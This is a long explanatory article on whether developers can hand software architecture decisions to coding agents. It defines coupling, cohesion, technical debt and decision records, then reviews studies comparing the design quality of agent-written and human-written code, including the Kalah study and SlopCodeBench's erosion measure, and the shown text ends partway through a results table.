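# Deferring to Coding Agents on Software Architecture: When to Delegate the Design and How to Review It

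## What is handed over when an agent designs software

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks for a person. It uses a language model, an AI system that produces text, to read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until the model judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers reported using agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

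People who give an agent a task usually state what the software should do and leave the agent to decide how to arrange the code. These are decisions about software architecture, which engineers used to make before or while writing the code. Now the agent makes many of them during its run, and Ghimire and Damian remark in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) that nobody reviews some of them.

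### Parts, dependencies and owners

A large program is more than one person can keep in mind, so developers divide it into parts. Software architecture defines what the parts are, what each is responsible for, and which parts may depend on which others. One part depends on another if changing the second can force a change to the first.

An online shop might run several programs. Its order service records what each customer bought and where to send it, in a database table with one row for each order. A second program produces packing lists for the warehouse staff and prints address labels. A third manages customers' accounts, including their saved addresses. The warehouse program depends on the order service because it must be able to read each order. If developers rearrange the fields of an order, someone has to change the warehouse program too.

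Each piece of data needs an owner, the one part of the system whose code may change it. If the order service owns an order's delivery address, every other part must send the order service a request or keep a copy that can go out of date. Without an owner, several parts write to the same record under different rules, and nobody can change the record's format without checking all of them.

Something like this happened on a large scale with dates. Older programs stored the year as two digits, so 22 January 1989 became 890122. *Coupling and cohesion*, an Open University teaching text, points out that the format made sense because it saved space and dates sorted in the right order. But different developers read and manipulated the six digits in different ways. As the year 2000 approached, people had to investigate every module (part) of every application that used the format. The millennium bug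 would have been no great concern if there had been one consistent way of handling dates, independent of how the database stored them. The original choice became hard to reverse because so many modules relied on it.

Reversibility is also the closest thing the profession has to a test of which choices are architectural. The software author Martin Fowler calls the notion of architecture hazily defined in his *Software Architecture Guide*. He recounts an exchange with Ralph Johnson, who saw no objective way to say what is fundamental in a system and preferred to speak of the decisions people wish they could get right early. Fowler wrote in a 2003 column, which Brodwall excerpts in *Fowler on Architecture* (2003), that people wish this because they see those decisions as hard to change. A design decision, then, is a choice about structure, data, technology or interfaces that later code will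 depend on, even if the choice is only one line long.

### The vocabulary of change

Most software design terms describe what happens when somebody later changes the code. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in others. Edward Yourdon and Larry Constantine arrived at the term by examining programs to find out what made them so expensive. The programmer Kent Beck writes in *Coupling* (2022) that in all the expensive ones, changing one element meant changing others. For example, if the shop's warehouse program reads the orders table directly, renaming a column can stop the labels from printing.

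In an earlier essay, *Coupling and cohesion* (2009), Beck added that coupling does harm only when someone makes a change that spreads through it. For example, tying a system to one vendor's database causes problems only if the owners switch databases. Judging a design in advance therefore means guessing which changes are likely, and knowledge of the business helps with that guess at least as much as knowledge of the code.

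Cohesion is the degree to which the contents of one part belong together. In the Open University text's example of a hotel, the module that represents a room could also collect the income from letting it, but a separate billing module is more cohesive, especially if the hotel also sells meals to people who are not staying there. Higher cohesion makes low coupling harder to achieve, because very small, single-purpose modules need many links between them to get anything done.

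Technical debt is the extra work that a present choice adds to future changes. In an example from Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019), a feature that would take four days in a clear structure takes six in a confusing one, and the two extra days are the interest. Cleaning up the structure takes five days. Doing that first is slower for a single feature (nine days against six) but faster for three similar features (17 days against 18), and each further feature saves two more days. Unlike a bank loan, technical debt accrues interest only when someone changes the code, so Fowler is content to leave ugly but stable code alone.

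A regression is behaviour that worked until a later change broke it. For example, the shop adds gift wrapping, and order confirmations stop going out. Developers guard against regressions with automated tests, which are small programs that run the software and compare the results with the expected ones.

A decision record is a short document stating a design decision, the reasons for it and the alternatives the team rejected. The shop might have a record stating that only the order service may change delivery addresses, because parcels went to old addresses when two programs could change them. Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) recommends keeping a record to a single page and never editing it once the team has accepted it. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record to replace the old one. Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions*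 (2011), where he argued that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a past decision can only blindly accept or change it. Either may turn out fine, but a team that accumulates decisions it doesn't understand becomes afraid to change anything, and a team that overturns them may destroy something whose purpose it never knew.

### Changing a delivery address

Suppose the shop now wants to let customers change the delivery address of an order they have already placed, and a developer gives the request to an agent working on the order service. The short path, meaning the smallest change that meets the stated request, is to add a form and write the new address straight into the orders table. The customer would see the new address on the screen, and a test that changes an address and reads it back would pass.

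The parcel may still go to the old house. A design that covers the whole system has to settle several things the request doesn't mention. The form should first check whether the parcel has left. If it has, the form should refuse the change or start another process, such as a redirection by the carrier. Someone also has to decide which part of the system owns the address. The order has one, the customer's account has another, and the warehouse program may hold a third, copied when packing began. A related decision is whether a change to the order should alter the saved address too. Finally, the warehouse has to be told of the change, which takes a message and a rule for what happens if the message arrives after the label has been printed.

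### How a coding agent works through a task

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the Codex coding agent works. The program around the model first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, rules about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is an instruction to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model produces a message and no further tool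 call.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, acting and verifying. An agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. Given the address request, it would probably search the order service for code that handles addresses, read it, and perhaps write a plan (Claude Code has a mode that proposes a plan without editing anything). Then it would add the form, run the tests and report back.

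According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Much of the evidence for that judgement comes from the tests, and the order service's tests will cover a warehouse label only if someone thought to write a test for it.

A new Claude Code session also contains none of the earlier conversations. According to Anthropic, the agent still has access to the project's files and their recorded history, a context file of standing instructions if the developers have written one, and notes it saved earlier, of which at most the first 200 lines load at the start. In a long session, the text can exceed what the model can take in at once. The program then replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the session.

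Files show what a system does but much less about why. De La Cruz makes this point in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), drawing on the software researcher Ipek Ozkaya: architecture decisions contain the reasons for a structure, and generated code does not automatically conform to reasons that nobody wrote into it. Much of that knowledge is in developers' heads, as Peter Naur argued. Human newcomers pick it up over weeks, from the code and from colleagues. An agent can read the code quickly and ask questions of whoever is at the keyboard, but it keeps only what is in the files and notes. Ghimire and Damian call it a newcomer at the start of every session, which puts it in the position of Nygard's newcomer each time.

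Claude Code also needs permission to read files outside the folder where the developer started it. If another team keeps the warehouse program in a different folder, the agent may see no sign that the warehouse has its own copy of the address.

### Delegation and deference

A developer can use an agent without handing over any design. She may already have decided that the order service owns the delivery address, refuses changes to it once the parcel has left, and sends the warehouse a message that the warehouse must confirm. The agent then only writes the code for it. She delegates the design when she lets the agent produce it and then judges it herself, and she defers when she accepts it on the agent's judgement instead of her own. The agent's output could be identical in both cases, but when she delegates, she checks for herself such things as what happens if the address changes after the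 parcel has left.

Writers on AI agents often use the word delegation more broadly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. It notes that older automation had a fixed set of actions, whereas agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, with clear specifications of roles and boundaries. In design work, discretion matters most, because a request to let customers change an address leaves nearly everything undecided. Accountability is harder to hand over, since customers will still complain to the shop when a parcel goes astray.

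The agent's discretion also changes the order of the human's work. In Sheridan's classic account of people supervising autopilots and industrial robots, the supervisor plans, teaches the machine the plan and then monitors it. Park, Arvi and colleagues, in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and found that teaching generally came after review. That fits a machine that works out for itself how to reach the goal, because the developer often discovers which instructions it needed only after seeing what it chose.

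In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange argues that a user should treat a reliable AI system's output as one weighty reason among others, not as a replacement for their own reasons. The argument for replacement is that if the system consistently beats the user, mixing in the user's opinion only lowers accuracy. Lange rejects this partly because AI systems give few signs by which a user could tell a bad answer from a good one. On his view, the user still defers by default to a system proven to be superior, but holds back if the question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, if the system shows recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

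That last condition often comes up in architecture. A reviewer who knows that the warehouse copies addresses at packing time has such evidence. Lange's account applies only in part, because he writes about systems that supply information, and a design is a plan, which can't be true or false. But a design rests on premises that can be, such as "no other program keeps a copy of this address".

Vibe coding is the most deferential way to use a coding agent. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as relying on generated code without inspecting it line by line. Experienced developers mostly did not work that way in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observed sessions and 99 survey answers, found that they planned, supervised agents closely and kept them away from core business logic, though they did not always read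 the code. Agents have improved a good deal since then, and developers' habits may have changed too.

Checking code line by line is different from judging its design. A developer could check every line of the new address form, find no fault in it and still defer completely to the agent on who owns the address. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. This finding concerns permissions, not designs, but it shows that developers who review code carefully don't always review the agent's other work as closely.

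### Who designs software when no agent does

Whether an agent's design is good enough depends partly on who would otherwise do the design, and that person often isn't an architect by title. In *Hidden or Formal Architects* (2026), Borowa, Nowak and Nowak surveyed 54 practitioners from different companies and interviewed seven of them. Two of the 54 held the title of architect, and 38 worked in teams with no formal architect. Yet 21 reported that an architect frequently or always took part in decisions, more than the 16 whose teams formally had one. Borowa and colleagues infer that some teams have informal architects, whom colleagues treat as the architect regardless of their job title.

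Groups usually made the decisions, with a senior developer, a specialist or a technical lead having the final say. Juniors took part less, but only 26% of them never did. Developers with four to ten years' experience made such decisions slightly more often than their seniors, and the interviews suggested that this was because the seniors were busy and passed the decisions down. People were therefore already delegating design to each other. But in large organisations, enterprise architects make the strategic choices and hand them to the teams, and every respondent from a team of more than 20 people thought an architect was necessary.

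The researchers recruited their small, mostly Polish and European sample at two career fairs and through social media. An earlier survey of 101 people from software-architecture communities found only five whose projects lacked an architect. Both recruiting methods bias the results, so the share of teams without an architect across the industry remains uncertain.

Interviewees repeatedly said that experience gives someone authority over design decisions, and one said the informal architect is usually the person with "the most experience in the given project". An agent starting a new session has no experience in the project, whatever its model's training covered about software in general. The fair comparison is between the agent and a developer who knows the project, may have discussed the design with colleagues, and is short of time.

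## How agents' designs compare with engineers' designs for the same problem

One experiment comes close to a fair comparison of people and AI models. Postgraduate students and language models wrote the same board game from the same requirements, and only programs that passed the same tests counted. But the people were students, and the game is far smaller than the shop's order system. Studies of larger software are closer to ordinary work, but none of those covered here had people and agents design the same thing.

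### The same game written by students and by models

Kalah is a two-player board game. Each player has six pits called houses, which start with four seeds each, and another pit called the store. Players take turns sowing seeds around the board, and the one who collects more wins. Writing the game in Java is the first assignment in a postgraduate course on software maintainability at the University of Auckland. The students, who have already taken Java courses, work alone and usually hand in the program by the third week. The program must pass 19 tests that each play a complete game, and the students should aim for a maintainable design.

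*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) analysed 93 student programs from 2021, before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out, and 57 from 2024, when students could use such tools, though nobody knows how many did. As a check, the researchers had two models of that period, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, attempt the assignment 90 times each. Neither produced a program that passed every test, so the 2024 students probably did much of the work themselves.

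The models in the main comparison were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote the game 90 times under each of three prompts. When a program failed a test, the model received the error output and had up to five chances to repair the code. The 810 runs produced 795 working programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at the first attempt in 251 of its 270 runs, GPT-5.4 in 162 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18. The set-up was simpler than a coding agent's because the models could not search files or run commands, but they also had no existing project to explore.

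A Java program consists of classes. A class holds some data together with the methods (procedures) that work on it, and the running program creates objects from the class, so one House class can supply all 12 houses. Zhang and colleagues used software to count the classes and lines in each program and to measure each class's complexity (how many routes execution can take through its methods), coupling (how many other classes it has links with) and cohesion (how far its methods work on the same data). They used two other tools to look for 30 kinds of code smell, which are patterns, such as an overlong method, that often accompany a design problem. They also checked by hand, mainly from class names, whether six concepts in the requirements (board, game, player, pit, house and store) each had a class.

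The models' programs generally had fewer classes than the students' and less code, complexity and coupling in total. They also put more of their code in the largest class, which held a median of 41% to 52% of the code for the three models, compared with 31% for the students in 2021 and 40% in 2024. The students' programs represented a median of five of the six concepts in 2021 and four in 2024. GPT-5.4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs represented three, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's represented two. These figures are for the prompt with the most design guidance.

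| Share of programs with a class for the concept | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 82% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Game | 68% | 63% | 96% | 33% | 99% |
| Player | 86% | 98% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Pit | 63% | 32% | 24% | 12% | 1% |
| House | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Store | 70% | 51% | 19% | 12% | 0% |

The models almost always wrote classes for the board and the player but mostly left out one for the pits. When a model wrote a class for a concept, the running program nearly always created the right number of objects from it (two players, for example, or 12 houses). The 2021 students' programs did so in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the concept.

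GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote code with fewer smells per thousand lines than either group of students, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's code had more. The 2024 students' designs, like the models', had fewer classes and concepts than the 2021 students' designs, but the 2024 students' code had more smells. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students may have patched model-written code by hand and made it messier. That is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

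### What the prompts changed

All three prompts included instructions to follow ordinary Java conventions, such as meaningful names. One had no other design instructions. Another had one additional line, an instruction to produce a clear object-oriented design that fits the requirements. The most detailed prompt had instructions to build classes around the concepts in the requirements, give each class one responsibility, keep methods short and classes small, keep related data and behaviour together, and avoid unnecessary dependencies. The table gives medians.

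| Model | Design guidance | Classes | Lines of code | Share of code in largest class | Smells per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 4 | 205 | 50% | 54 |
| | One line | 5 | 227 | 42% | 51 |
| | Detailed | 5 | 245 | 41% | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 1 | 108 | 100% | 425 |
| | One line | 2 | 132 | 65% | 320 |
| | Detailed | 4 | 159 | 52% | 207 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 4 | 214 | 52% | 71 |
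| | One line | 6 | 290 | 43% | 20 |
| | Detailed | 6 | 301 | 43% | 16 |

Without design guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically wrote the whole game as a single class of about 108 lines. Each increase in guidance changed its programs considerably. For GPT-5.4, a single line of guidance produced nearly all the change, and the detailed prompt added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs changed least.

Adding one sentence that asks for a good design helps, but it didn't close the gap with the students. The detailed prompt included an instruction to match classes to the concepts in the requirements, but GPT-5.4 still did not write a House or Store class in any of its 90 programs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a person should decide on the classes and their responsibilities and leave more of the implementation to the model. They did not test whether naming the classes in the prompt would be enough,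 though Ghimire and Damian cite a separate study in which an architecture document brought a model's code closer to the intended design.

### Whether a missing class makes a design worse

Zhang and colleagues regard the missing concepts as oversimplification, but leaving them out can be reasonable. A program can store the Kalah board as a list of 14 numbers, with the seventh and last as the stores. This design is short and works, and anyone who knows the game could follow it. A program that uses one Pit class for both houses and stores would lose two out of six points on the researchers' count, even though nothing is obviously wrong with it.

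Which design is better depends on whether and how the program later changes, as Beck argued about coupling. Suppose someone wants a variant in which certain houses follow a special rule. In a program with a House class, the rule has an obvious place. In the version with 14 numbers, the programmer has to find every calculation that relies on positions in the list. If nobody ever changes the game, the extra classes only add code to read. The study can't show which design is better, because nobody changed any of the programs. It measured features that textbooks associate with easy changes, not the effort of making those changes.

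The concentration of code is harder to justify. When half of a program sits in one class, that class probably does several jobs, and a change to one can affect the others. This hardly matters in 159 lines, but it would be a real problem for the owners of a program a hundred times larger. The Kalah study can't show whether a model would still concentrate code this way at that size.

The students aren't an ideal comparison either. They were taking a course about maintainability, which may have encouraged them to write more classes than a working developer would for a game as small as Kalah. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the main patterns to change much with more experienced developers, because the task is within the students' abilities. That is a reasonable guess, but an expert might well write only three classes.

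Kalah also comes close to having a known good design, because its requirements name the things in the game and a standard textbook method turns such nouns into classes. The shop's requirements would also contain the noun "address", but the method doesn't help decide which part of the system owns the address, which is the difficult decision there.

### What the automatic measures miss

Some measures improve when a program leaves things out. Total complexity and coupling are obvious examples, since a program with one class can't have coupling between its own classes. Cohesion can mislead in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored better on it than the 2021 students did because most of its classes held very little data of their own. Its programs ran step by step and kept their data in temporary variables inside methods, so there was little shared data that some methods used and others didn't. With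 no design guidance, its typical single-class program got a perfect cohesion score.

The result most favourable to models has a similar weakness. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's solutions to short Python problems from contest and practice sites with human solutions, using SonarQube, a tool that checks code against a set of rules without running it. When GPT-4o was given plain prompts, the odds of a bug in its solutions were less than 1% of the odds in the human ones. SonarQube also estimated shorter fix times for problems in the model's code, 3.75 minutes against 7.20 on the easiest tasks, but the difference was less than a minute on the hardest.

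A "bug" here is a line that breaks one of SonarQube's rules for reliable code. The researchers ran a sample of 15 solutions from each group. All 15 human solutions worked, compared with eight that GPT-4o wrote from a plain prompt and 13 that it wrote when the prompt included sample human solutions. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on such problems wrote the cleanest code overall, but only seven of its 15 solutions worked. SonarQube rated an unused library import in one human solution as "critical".

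We can learn little about design from these results. The human programmers were solving puzzles, had no reason to expect that anyone would maintain their code, and probably cared only about getting the right answer. A solution of a few dozen lines also has hardly any architecture to judge. GPT-4o is also the model that failed to complete Kalah in all 90 attempts.

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to build ten web, mobile and utility projects that were more like the software businesses use. The projects averaged about 17,000 lines in 114 files. One researcher gave the agent a description of each project, had it write requirements and a task list, and corrected these where necessary. He then worked through the features one at a time, testing each, but wrote none of the code himself. The finished projects met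 91% of their requirements on average. In an earlier pilot without this procedure, projects stopped running or developed serious logical errors as they grew.

SonarQube then found 3,193 design problems, or about 19 per thousand lines, and a second tool, CodeScene, found 1,305, or about 8 per thousand. Duplicated code, overlong methods and complicated logic were among the most common. These are real faults. Duplicated code, for example, makes later changes riskier because a developer may correct one copy and miss another. But no human team built the same ten projects, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Cursor also selected the underlying model automatically, so the results can't be attributed to any particular model.

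SonarQube initially flagged 4,805 problems. Kashif and colleagues discarded a third of them as false alarms, including warnings about underscores in a WordPress plug-in's class names, even though WordPress's documentation recommends them. Many of the remaining problems, such as an awkwardly phrased condition, concern a few lines of code. Fixing them all could still leave design flaws, such as two parts of the system writing to the same record.

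### Whether more capable models write worse designs

In their review of earlier research, Ghimire and Damian also report that more capable models tend to write more bloated and more coupled code, and that detailed prompting does not prevent it. The claim comes from *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) and rests on little evidence. If it is true, waiting for better models probably won't fix the problem.

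The part about bloat comes from an experiment in which five models each made one attempt at 90 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-Coder 480B, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote 11 overlong methods. Its smaller 30B version wrote seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro five, Llama 3.3 none and the human contestants one. The humans had a different fault, storing data where only some of the methods needed it, in four cases. The counts include answers that did not work. Zhu and colleagues point out that the weaker models often failed with a short, inadequate answer, while the stronger ones failed with a long and thorough one. Part of the difference in the counts therefore reflects how complete a solution each model attempted, and the difference between 11 methods and seven is small.

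In the test of detailed prompting, the longer prompt was meant to encourage good practice, but it also gave the models a template and told them to put the core logic in its one method. The methods did not get shorter, which is unsurprising given that instruction.

To study coupling, the researchers used only Qwen3-Coder 480B, running in MetaGPT, a system that assigns roles such as architect and engineer to several agents. The model wrote 20 programs, covering five applications at four levels of complexity each. Longer programs had more architectural smells, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the number of lines and the number of smells. But this was a raw count, and a longer program has more places for a smell to occur. An experiment with one model also can't show what happens as models become more capable. The more detailed prompts asked for more features, such as coins and a menu of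 levels in an arcade game, but didn't contain more advice on design.

In the Kalah study, by contrast, the more capable Gemini model wrote less bloated code. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at getting the program right first time, and with the same detailed prompt it wrote 159 lines, compared with 245 for the older model, with less total coupling. GPT-5.4 wrote the longest programs of the three. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that design habits vary by model and don't simply get worse with ability. Consistent with the Kalah study, Zhu and colleagues found in early trials that agents given no instructions about structure often put everything into one script or one huge class, so the researchers added a request for separate modules to every prompt.

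### What happens in projects that adopt agents

In established software, an agent adds to a structure that people have already built and often still review. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied 74 open-source Java projects that had started to use agents, most often Claude Code. They identified these projects from the agents' configuration files and commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as co-author. They compared how each project changed with the change over the same months in 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agents. The data cover the six months before adoption, the month of adoption and the six months after.

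A tool called Arcan searched monthly snapshots of the code for four architectural smells:

- packages (groups of classes) or classes that depend on each other in a circle
- a package that depends on one more likely to change than itself
- a component with a great many links in both directions
- an oversized package with too many responsibilities

The number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison projects, which is indistinguishable from no change because the uncertainty ranges from about 8% fewer to 11% more.

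Meanwhile, the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. The same number of smells was spread over more code, so this drop doesn't show that agents improve architecture. Larsen and Moghaddam make this point and warn against any measure per line of code when the tool under study changes how many lines people produce. The same caution applies to the smell counts in the Kalah study, where the programs also differed in length.

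This is still the most reassuring result for agents, because the projects were real and the comparison was careful. An earlier study by He and colleagues, whose method Larsen and Moghaddam adapted, found that code complexity rose by 41% in projects that adopted Cursor. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that both results could hold if agents write tangled code inside a package but respect the boundaries between packages, though nobody has tested this.

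This result has several limitations. The projects were mature, so people had settled the main structure before agents worked on them. Maintainers may have rejected or corrected poor designs before accepting them, in which case the result reflects the work of agents and reviewers together. Six months is also a short period. Ghimire and Damian cite SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extend a program and their code deteriorates faster than people's.

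Arcan also checks only a narrow part of architecture, namely which classes and packages use which others. If the shop's warehouse program reads the orders table directly, a tool like this would find nothing wrong, because the warehouse code and the ordering code don't refer to each other. It would also miss unclear ownership of the delivery address.

People also cite refactoring statistics as evidence that agents avoid architectural work. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. In *Here's where AI coding agents are delivering reliable code refactoring*, a blog post for the software company LinearB, Pearson reports that 43.0% of agents' refactorings are high-level, compared with 54.9% of human developers'. He advises managers to leave architectural decisions to experienced engineers.

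*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects. The first version of the paper counted 15,451 refactorings in those commits. The current version counts 51,412 and classifies 52.4% of them as high-level, which reduces the gap between agents and humans in that share from about 12 percentage points to 2.5. The researchers now describe agents and humans as refactoring at similar levels.

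Even the larger gap would have been weak evidence about architecture. In this research, "high-level" means that a change affects how a class or method appears to the rest of the program, such as renaming a method or adding a parameter. An agent could make a hundred high-level refactorings by renaming methods and leave the architecture unchanged. The human figure also comes from earlier research on other code, and OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the agents' commits, so this is not really a comparison of agents in general with people on the same task.

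Horikawa and colleagues also found that only 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits aimed to remove duplication and 4.6% to make code reusable, compared with 13.7% and 12.9% for humans in earlier work. That fits the duplicated code in the Cursor projects. But a language model assigned these motives, mostly from the descriptions of the changes, and it put more than half of the commits under "maintainability", which could easily include some that removed duplication or made code reusable. Developers may also have asked the agents to tidy code and done the restructuring themselves.

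### What would count as better

A better design does its present job and makes the changes that are actually needed later easier and safer. To test this, researchers could give experienced architects and agents the same brief for an ordinary business system, such as a shop's orders, accounts and warehouse, and the same chance to question the people who run it. Other developers would then make the same series of changes to each version, without knowing whether an architect or an agent had designed it. The researchers would choose the changes beforehand and record the hours spent, the parts of the system affected and the regressions. They wouldn't need a model answer, so two quite different designs could both do well.

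It would also have to cover things that smell detectors don't look for, because a design that is easy to change could still send parcels to the wrong house. For the shop, these include what happens when a message to the warehouse arrives late, who can see customers' addresses, and what the system costs to run.

None of the six studies measured the work of experienced architects. If they included human work, it came from students, contest entrants or open-source developers. The briefs were also unusually complete. Kalah's requirements covered the whole game and came with all 19 tests, so neither the students nor the models had to discover unstated requirements. An architect working on the shop's address form would have to ask whether the warehouse keeps its own copy of the address, and these experiments can't show how often an agent would ask.

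## What later changes cost when they build on an agent's code

The Kalah study could describe the programs' designs but not how much work it would take to change them, because nobody changed the programs afterwards. The amount of work depends on the change. For example, if the shop's warehouse program reads the orders table directly, storing addresses in a new format means changing two programs, but adding gift wrapping probably takes no more work than it would with another design.

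The only way to judge a design is therefore to change it, and the judgment depends on which changes people ask for. An experiment also has to separate the effect of the old code from the difficulty of the new task. In three experiments from 2026, SlopCodeBench, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, agents made later changes to code that agents had written. The results seem to conflict at first.

### Agents extending their own programs

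*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with the program it has written so far and a description of new behaviour to add. It can't see the earlier conversation or the later checkpoints. The description specifies only the program's inputs and required outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and everything from the earlier checkpoints.

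One of the problems is to write a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it only has to find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by structure, such as finding every call to a function, whatever its arguments. Text patterns can't do that reliably, so the program now needs a parser for each language to work out the code's grammatical structure. The fourth checkpoint adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

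An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the program at the first checkpoint has to rewrite that code at the second and again at the fifth. If it instead keeps all language-specific code behind one interface, it can add a component for each new language and leave the rest alone. Both programs would pass the first checkpoint's tests. The first description contains a hint that other languages may follow, because each search rule has an optional list of languages even though only Python is allowed. In one agent's solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule.

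### How the erosion score works

Orlanski and colleagues call this pattern structural erosion. The agent keeps adding branches to a function that is already complicated, until a few functions hold most of the program's complexity. To measure it, they first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

As in the Kalah study, complexity counts the routes through the code. A function without branches scores 1, and each decision, such as an "if", adds 1. Taking the square root of the length stops long but simple functions from dominating. Erosion is the share of the program's total function mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10.

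Here are three invented functions from the shop:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print an address label | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Check a postcode | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Save an order | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |

The total mass is 200. Only the function that saves orders has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75.

Now suppose that letting customers change an address takes five more decisions and 44 more lines. If the agent puts them into the function that saves orders, that function's complexity rises to 20 and its length to 144 lines. Its mass becomes 20 × 12 = 240, and erosion rises to 240 ÷ 290, or 0.83. If the agent instead writes a separate function with a complexity of 6 and 49 lines, that function's mass is 6 × 7 = 42, and erosion falls to 150 ÷ 242, or 0.62.

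The cut-off at 10 makes the score easy to lower without improving the code. An agent could split the original order-saving function into two functions with a complexity of 8 each, and erosion would drop to zero even if neither made sense without the other.

The researchers' other measure is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

### What happened to the programs

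None of the 15 models solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This standard is harsh because a mistake at the second checkpoint counts against all the later ones unless it is repaired. GPT-5.5 passed the tests for the new requirements alone at 55 checkpoints (28.1%). So at nearly half of those 55, the new feature worked but something from an earlier checkpoint didn't.

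Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one of the worst cases, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line program whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function's complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass increased by a factor of about 18. Opus started with Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the end it had replaced this with a handwritten loop that handled seven options, using an almost identical pair of branches for each.

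Code from different models degrades in different ways. In a blog post on an earlier round of results, Orlanski described Claude Opus 4.6 as copying and pasting, and GPT-5.3 Codex as adding too much abstraction. Both still wrote huge functions.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-written open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each project's history. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Little-known hobby projects scored about the same as major frameworks, so the gap wasn't limited to code from elite teams. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which the researchers could measure a trend.

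The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' programs. I would put less weight on this number because checkpoints and commits aren't comparable steps. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit to a large project may barely change the average. The people were also writing different software, so the type of program may explain some of the gap in levels.

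### What cleaner code did for the next checkpoint

Erosion matters only if it makes later work harder, and in SlopCodeBench it hardly predicted that. A program's erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. The program's length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

The researchers also tried prompting the agent for cleaner code. The basic prompt contained little more than an instruction to solve the task. A quality prompt added instructions to avoid huge functions, long if-else chains, heavy nesting and needless checks. A planning prompt listed much the same habits to avoid and included instructions to plan first, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor it.

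| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Quality | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Planning | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
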